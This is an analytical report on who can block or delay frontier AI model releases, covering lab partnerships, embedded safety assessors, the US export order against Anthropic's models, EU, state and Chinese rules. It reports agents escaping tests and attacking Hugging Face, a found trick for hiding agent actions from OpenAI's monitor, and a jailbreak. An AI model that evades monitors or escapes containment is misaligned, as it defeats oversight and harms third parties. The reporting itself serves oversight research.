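The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) run by Microsoft and OpenAI looked like a case of joint approval. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would be reviewed before its first release or "downstream deployment". The review included assessing what the model could do. Microsoft dated the process to 2021, well before any law required it, and wrote that the companies had used it on several models, including GPT-4.

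By then Microsoft had already bypassed the board at least once, when it tested GPT-4 in 2022 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which reported that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models, but later that month the company confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the board's approval.

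OpenAI's directors had their own complaint about the Indian test, which Sam Altman did not tell them about at a board meeting he attended, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. The article adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations circulating about Altman's dismissal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

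Here the partner ignored the lab, whereas people usually worry that the lab will ignore its partner. Microsoft evidently had a working copy of GPT-4 or access to one, so OpenAI's objection could not physically stop the test. A joint board can control a model only while neither company can deploy it alone, or while both expect to suffer for doing so. Microsoft does not seem to have suffered much, since its partnership with OpenAI grew afterwards.

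The second dispute was over whether a model needed a review at all. In a video deposition shown in court in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who then headed the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a similar account in her own deposition, though she probably knew of the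 conversation second-hand.

The record is less clear on what happened to GPT-4 Turbo next. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released it without a safety review. Murati apparently said the model did go through the board. If so, the review worked because she didn't take Altman's word for it. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness for Musk, asked to assume that Molo's version was true, said a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive. Because that opinion rests on a hypothetical, it isn't evidence of what Altman did. Murati also called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between Altman and Kwon, which is milder than an accusation of lying and leaves some room for a misunderstanding.

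It is also unclear which board Murati meant. Futurism calls it an internal safety board, and Peters describes it as the company's. She most likely meant the joint DSB, since the name matches, but then it is odd that nobody in these accounts asks what Microsoft thought. If OpenAI's lawyers could decide alone whether a model needed a joint review, Microsoft's right to take part depended on how they read the thresholds. GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of a model the board had already seen, and a lawyer could have honestly argued that it did or did not need a joint review.

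It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks gives Microsoft a role in approving releases. The Safety Advisory Group now does the work that Microsoft described in 2023, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a launch. The DSB may survive in an unpublished contract, perhaps as a forum for models that Microsoft builds into its own products, but nothing suggests that it reviewed GPT-6 Astra. An official who relied on Microsoft's 2023 account and asked Microsoft to delay an OpenAI launch would probably not succeed.

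### The expert panel on artificial general intelligence

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Microsoft that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until then, OpenAI's board could declare AGI alone, and doing so could end Microsoft's rights to the technology that followed. The panel protected Microsoft against a declaration made early for commercial reasons.

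Under the 2025 terms, once a declaration was verified, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to run OpenAI's API. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have kept until 2030. Its licence to use OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032 either way.

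None of this gave the panel a say over releases. OpenAI could have launched an extremely dangerous model without declaring AGI, and the panel would have had nothing to verify. It could also have declared AGI based on a model it never intended to sell. If the panel had disagreed with a declaration, OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft and the model would have stayed on sale.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract again in April 2026, and little now seems to depend on the panel. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a cap. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud. The panel may still formally exist, but the payments and the exclusivity were most of what it had to decide.

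### Cloud companies that are also investors

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. All three sell these labs' models to their own cloud customers. Their full distribution contracts are not public, so outsiders have to infer their rights from ordinary commercial practice. A cloud company can normally leave a model out of its catalogue, offer it only to some customers, add filters or stop selling it. A contract might narrow that freedom, for example by requiring the company to list each new model within a set number of days.

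Wang wants the company that takes a business action to have the final say over it, and his argument supports respecting such refusals. He warns that a developer with too much control over how others use its models would have "authority without consequence". A cloud company that sells a faulty model loses customers and may face claims from them, so it has good grounds for deciding what it sells. This reasoning doesn't give the cloud company a say over what the developer sells elsewhere.

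A partner's refusal hurts a lab less when the lab can sell the model elsewhere. If a cloud company accounts for 30% of Alder's sales and half of those customers would move to Alder's own service, a refusal costs Alder 15% of its sales and the launch goes ahead. An exclusive partner has more leverage. While OpenAI's API had to run on Azure, a refusal by Microsoft could have kept a model from every business that used the API, although OpenAI could still have offered it in ChatGPT. The April 2026 amendment removed most of that leverage.

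Cloud partners also supply the computers that labs use to train and run their models, and cutting off that supply would hurt a lab far more than leaving its model out of a catalogue. But doing so would probably breach the partner's contract and would certainly reduce the value of its stake in the lab. The threat is therefore most believable in a crisis that already endangers the investment, as in November 2023, when Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board but could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

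### What OpenAI's outside assessors may see and publish

For several years, labs have invited outsiders to test their models. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model to testers including the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. It can choose not to invite any of them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes even its agreements with the two government institutes as voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful.

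In 2026 OpenAI began letting assessors work on its premises. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes their findings, including a trick agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The two organisations could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

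In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Allowing this time is common practice in computer security, where early publication can help an attacker. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Paid by OpenAI? | A notable limit |
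|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Yes | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Yes | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No | Its first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

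Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives the payment details and adds that METR and Transluce may accept free computing. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also comments that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

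Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). They may also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts of earlier runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

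Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If redactions affect the conclusions, Transluce can tell readers. Apollo's terms are similar, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the point independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. These terms are better than those of the summer, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions, because a reader who knows that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight.

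The assessors can see much less than OpenAI's employees can, although in September Altman pledged employee-level access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employees' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

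None of the four has a published right to delay or forbid a release. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The SSC will also get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. An outside reviewer under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cannot stop a launch either.

### Whether publication is enough without a veto

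Those who think assessors don't need a veto can argue that the threat of exposure is enough to deter a risky release. In the earlier example of an executive weighing internal advice, she gained 100 by releasing a risky model and lost 300 if she was exposed. If an outsider is certain to publish a damaging report, she therefore fixes the problem or waits.

That result depends on readers believing the report. If redactions remove the evidence and the conclusion alone does her only a quarter as much harm, her expected loss is 75 and she releases the model. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the assessments are already not fully independent because OpenAI controls their scope, staff and interviewees. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors have confirmed most of the terms the article objects to.

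Timing is a more serious problem than redaction. A new model is normally internal-only until its launch, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models. If it found something alarming in December and OpenAI released the model in January, Transluce could warn the public only after the release. Executives might still be restrained by fear of that later report, but customers, officials and others who could have objected before the launch would not have had the information.

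The SSC could have the unredacted report before a release decision. Such a report is probably more useful to the committee than to anyone else, because the committee can act on what it learns but otherwise depends on the company for information. An assessor with a convincing case could in effect stop a model by persuading the committee. This works only if the subject is within the assessor's scope and the report arrives before the decision, and six weeks is a long time in a launch schedule. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a second assessment in early 2027 that examines how test results inform release decisions.

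The summer's review of the monitoring system is the best available evidence that outsiders can change what a lab does, because OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws the review found. But METR and Redwood published their summary in October, after the fixes, so the private report seems to have been mainly responsible for them. Two competent researchers and a willing company might have reached the same result without publishing anything.

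There are also good reasons not to give assessors a veto. They can be wrong, and most of the harm from a mistaken delay falls on others. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its members, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Analysis done under these conditions is a reasonable basis for a published report with caveats, but a poor one for forbidding a release.

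A contract could instead let an assessor suspend a launch for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, while the SSC read the assessor's findings and replied in writing. The SSC would still make the decision, but before the launch. A false alarm would delay the launch by those two weeks. However, OpenAI chooses its assessors and approves their staff, so it would have a reason to pick organisations that it expected never to use this right.

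## What governments can block, delay or withdraw

A government can take a model off the market against its developer's wishes, which no business partner or outside evaluator can currently do. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026. Most other government powers over releases are slower or narrower, and some only require a company to explain how it makes its decisions.

If Alder, the invented lab, needs a government's approval to launch a model, officials can delay or block the launch by withholding it. If the government can only order a withdrawal, Alder can launch first, and officials have to notice any problem while people are already using the model. A government may also fine Alder afterwards, but a fine, like damages for a broken contract, deters a launch only if it exceeds what the launch would earn. A law can also require Alder to state who in the company is responsible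 for managing dangerous capabilities, which gives officials someone to contact but doesn't by itself stop a launch.

### The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was the public version, and Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, went to a much smaller group. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

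The instrument was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

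Commerce cited two legal provisions in the letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports that might serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including people from countries outside that set, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

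Commerce's order restricted access only for users who were not American, and Anthropic could have applied for licences to serve them, so the order did not formally require a withdrawal. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

Even a good nationality check might not have been enough. If four million of Alder's users were foreign nationals, a check that caught 99% of them would still miss 40,000, and giving each of them access could count as an unlicensed export. Violations carry criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many people also reach a model through another company's software, in which case the developer doesn't know who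 they are. A lab that solved these problems could keep its American users during the next such order, so the worldwide effect of June's letter came partly from a gap in Anthropic's systems.

The government acted because of a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the report to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it to officials. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

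It is unclear who in the government made the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had also raised concerns. Lutnick had the formal authority, but much of the real authority may have belonged to whoever judged the jailbreak. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and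 Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not need their agreement.

On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. This decision makes sense only if the main concern was who had access, because a short list of known companies is much easier to supervise than the public.

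Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after talks with Anthropic, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The reported terms give Anthropic a strong reason to learn Commerce's view of its next model before launch, although they do not give Commerce the right to approve it.

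### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce's legal position was uncertain, mainly because a customer who types a question into Claude never receives the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor's analysis from three days after the order, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

- The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak.
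- Some outputs might count as controlled technology, for example instructions for building a tool that the rules already cover.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

The letter named the models rather than particular outputs, and Anthropic understood it to prohibit all access by foreigners. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was "facially plausible" if the facts about Anthropic's safeguards supported a blanket ban.

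Harvard Law Review is more doubtful of Commerce's authority. To cover foreign nationals in the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. If using Fable is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals in the United States.

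Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs of doing this to Claude, so it would struggle to deny the danger. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can do this with effort, yet the regulations explicitly exclude such programs (object code) from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one. The analogy seems right as a reading of the existing rules, but it gives no reason to keep them.

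In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Members presumably thought existing law did not clearly cover such use. The government could also have tried to put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights.

No court had ruled on the order's legality when it ended. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the order's withdrawal a week later probably left the judge with little to decide. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. Two models were offline for 18 days under a power of doubtful legality, because a company in Anthropic's position has to comply while any court challenge proceeds. Commerce could use the power again on the same basis, though perhaps not against a lab willing to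 spend months in court.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order was not such a process. Its complaint about consistency is also reasonable. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any frontier model could stay on sale.

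Export law is also poorly suited to preventing many of the harms that make a release safety-relevant. It cannot keep a dangerous model from an American criminal, except incidentally, when a lab cuts off access for everyone, and it cannot retrieve weights that a developer has already published.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory approval. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", and can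 help the government choose those partners. The review period therefore ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only that section, so it does not guarantee that a lab will never need a licence. Section 5 preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers on 12 June.

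The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was ready, but the official who confirmed this did not describe its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Developers had presumably learned more at a White House meeting in August, but the public could not check the government's actions against the framework.

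CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older ones. Meta had not signed one by 24 June, when *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was pressing it to do so.

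CAISI's position is weak for such an important tester. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it has no permanent legal standing, and officials forced out its previous director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. The executive order doesn't mention CAISI. It assigns the design of the review to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, while Commerce is only consulted through NIST. Yet Commerce wrote the letter that shut off Fable, even though Anthropic had worked with the government on testing the model's safeguards before launch. A lab could satisfy the NSA's reviewers and still receive a similar letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick a week later.

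The review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Asked in July how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's pathway, S&P Global reports.

The threat works better the more a shutdown would cost Alder. Suppose the review would delay Alder's launch by the full 30 days, and a letter from Commerce would take the model offline for 18 days, as one did with Fable. If a day offline costs Alder the same as a day of delay, Alder should refuse the review even if it expects a letter. But a sudden shutdown also breaks products that customers have built, so a day offline might cost five times as much as a day of delay. Eighteen days offline would then cost as much as 90 days of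 delay, and Alder should accept the review if it thinks the chance of a letter is above one in three. Running the review alongside Alder's own tests would shorten the delay, so Alder should then accept at an even lower chance of a letter.

OpenAI accepted a restriction without any published order. In late June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite what OpenAI considered optimal. OpenAI may have complied because it feared a letter like Anthropic's, wanted to show goodwill, or shared the government's concerns. Lutnick made it even harder to tell voluntary cooperation from a requirement when he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law or published framework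 requires Commerce to approve a model. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary.

### The European Commission's power to recall

The European Union has a much clearer legal basis. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, but they must notify it when a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has reached this threshold once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

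The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. This makes the process slower than an "is informed" letter but gives the company a chance to answer the evidence. The Commission's power also applies only within the EU. If it blocked a model there, people elsewhere could still use it, so the block would do little against a cyberattack launched from outside the EU.

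The EU also addresses responsibility inside companies through a voluntary Code of Practice, which helps signatories show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 8 requires signatories to define "clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at every level of the organisation. They must assign responsibility for oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give those responsible enough resources. Another commitment requires them to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

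Commitment 8 comes closer than any other rule described here to requiring companies to say who is in charge, but a company can comply without naming an individual. OpenAI, for example, gives oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The Commission can contact that board, but the people who decide on a launch are more likely to be in San Francisco. Signatories also have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where publishing one helps with assessing or reducing the risks. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public does about who decides.

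### American states and internal governance

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not let the state block a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model", and how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law does not require the company to name the person who makes the decision, which may help explain why OpenAI's framework for California could omit that person.

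The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in under an hour, so the fine alone would rarely change a launch date. The duty to follow the published framework probably matters more because it lets a court examine what was a voluntary promise, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law dropped that ban and adopted California's approach, including a published framework with similar terms on internal governance. Its deadlines for reporting incidents are stricter than California's, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The ban would have let New York challenge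 a particular launch as too dangerous, but now the state will mostly have to show that a company misled it or broke its own rules. Illinois lawmakers also considered the subject in SB 315.

### Registration in China

China requires many public generative AI services to get approval before launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a chatbot for the general public must register before it launches. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China examine the application first, and the national office makes the final decision. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

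Officials can hold back a launch by not completing its registration, just as someone with an approval right on a company's board can by withholding approval. However, the review concentrates on different dangers from those in American safety frameworks. The technical standard behind it calls for providers to test whether a model refuses prohibited questions, many of them political, and whether it answers permitted ones, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into networks.

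The Interim Measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt models that companies use internally, and they do not clearly apply to publishing weights for developers abroad. Beijing may well be able to stop such a release informally.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has filed over these cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

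Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law by telling the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also argues that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community. His office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

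Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its testing and development safe. He also wants financial penalties and, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), any profits from the risky practices.

None of this would directly block a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and the reported requests do not include withdrawing a product. A court order on testing could still delay future models, since OpenAI cannot responsibly launch a model it hasn't tested. If a judge required stronger isolation for every cyber evaluation, each new model would wait until the isolated environment was ready. The judge would first have to specify what "safely" requires, and a case like this can take years unless the court grants an early injunction. OpenAI will probably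 release several more models before a final judgment.

The choice of defendants could matter because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and an order that binds the Foundation would reach the people with that power. Bonta also has influence through the 2025 agreement that OpenAI signed with his office, which protects the committee's authority but does not let him halt a model himself.

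OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found, according to The Vanguard USA. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Other labs' agents have also broken out of tests, which might persuade a judge that OpenAI wasn't unusually careless but doesn't rebut the claim that it misled people about its controls.

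The dispute over information may matter as much as the relief Bonta seeks. His complaint describes OpenAI's replies to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, four months after the attack the state knew little more than the public did, despite its power to investigate. Litigation gives him stronger tools for obtaining documents, which could show who at OpenAI decided to resume the tests.

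| Authority | Power over a release | Trigger | Used by early December 2026? | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require an export licence for a named model | Its own finding of a national-security risk | Yes, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Anthropic |
| US government, by informal request | Ask for a limited rollout, with no published power to compel one | Its own concerns | Yes, June 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.6) |
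| NSA and CAISI | Classify or test a model before release, but not forbid it | A developer's agreement to take part | Yes, over 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026 | Labs with testing agreements |
| European Commission | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU, backed by fines | Need for action under the AI Act | No known recall | None known |
| California, under SB 53 | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Breach of the law or of the company's own framework | No known penalty | None known |
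| California, under unfair-competition and nuisance law | Ask a court to order changes, penalties and surrender of profits | Alleged deception and danger to the public | Yes, suit pending since 16 November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations | Breach of the law | No, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
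| Cyberspace Administration of China | Withhold registration, which keeps a public service from opening | Launch of a service that could shape public opinion | Yes, routinely | Providers of public services in mainland China |

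## How outsiders judge who is in charge

Regulators, partners and rivals infer who decided on a release from published policies, signatures, testimony, announcements and earlier disputes, because they almost never see a lab make the decision. Companies mostly produce this evidence for other purposes, such as complying with a law or winning a lawsuit, so outsiders can easily read too much into it.

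### Policies, signatures, witnesses and precedents

A published policy is the best place to start because it sets out who is supposed to decide, but it may be out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still applied in September 2026, although Not For Private Gain points out that the text predates the company's restructuring. The framework does not distinguish the company from the nonprofit. It also omits the Safety and Security Committee (SSC)'s right to require a halt, which the attorneys general negotiated six months after the framework was published, so someone who read only the framework would underestimate the committee's authority.

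A signature on an official filing shows who is legally responsible for its contents. US securities law requires a company's chief executive, chief financial officer and most of its directors to sign the registration statement for a share sale. Anthropic's chief financial officer therefore had to sign its S-1, but has no role in approving models under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Government signatures can mislead in the same way. Howard Lutnick signed the June letter about Claude Fable 5, but other officials had apparently assessed the jailbreak that prompted it.

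Testimony is often more informative, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, revealed in court that his committee had requested delays, six months after he refused to discuss the matter with a reporter. But witnesses answer only what lawyers ask, and lawyers choose their questions to win a case. An answer to a narrow question about staffing can sound like a statement about who runs the company.

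The person who announces a delay may simply be the one best able to explain it. OpenAI probably had Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, speak about GPT-6.1 Astra because Jain could discuss the model's behaviour more credibly than a press officer.

People also judge authority by who prevailed in the most recent dispute. Sam Altman did so himself when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that he told the court the board had been legally able to fire him in 2023 but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then had him clarify that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suggests that staff and investors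 overruled the board, while the second suggests that the board made every decision itself.

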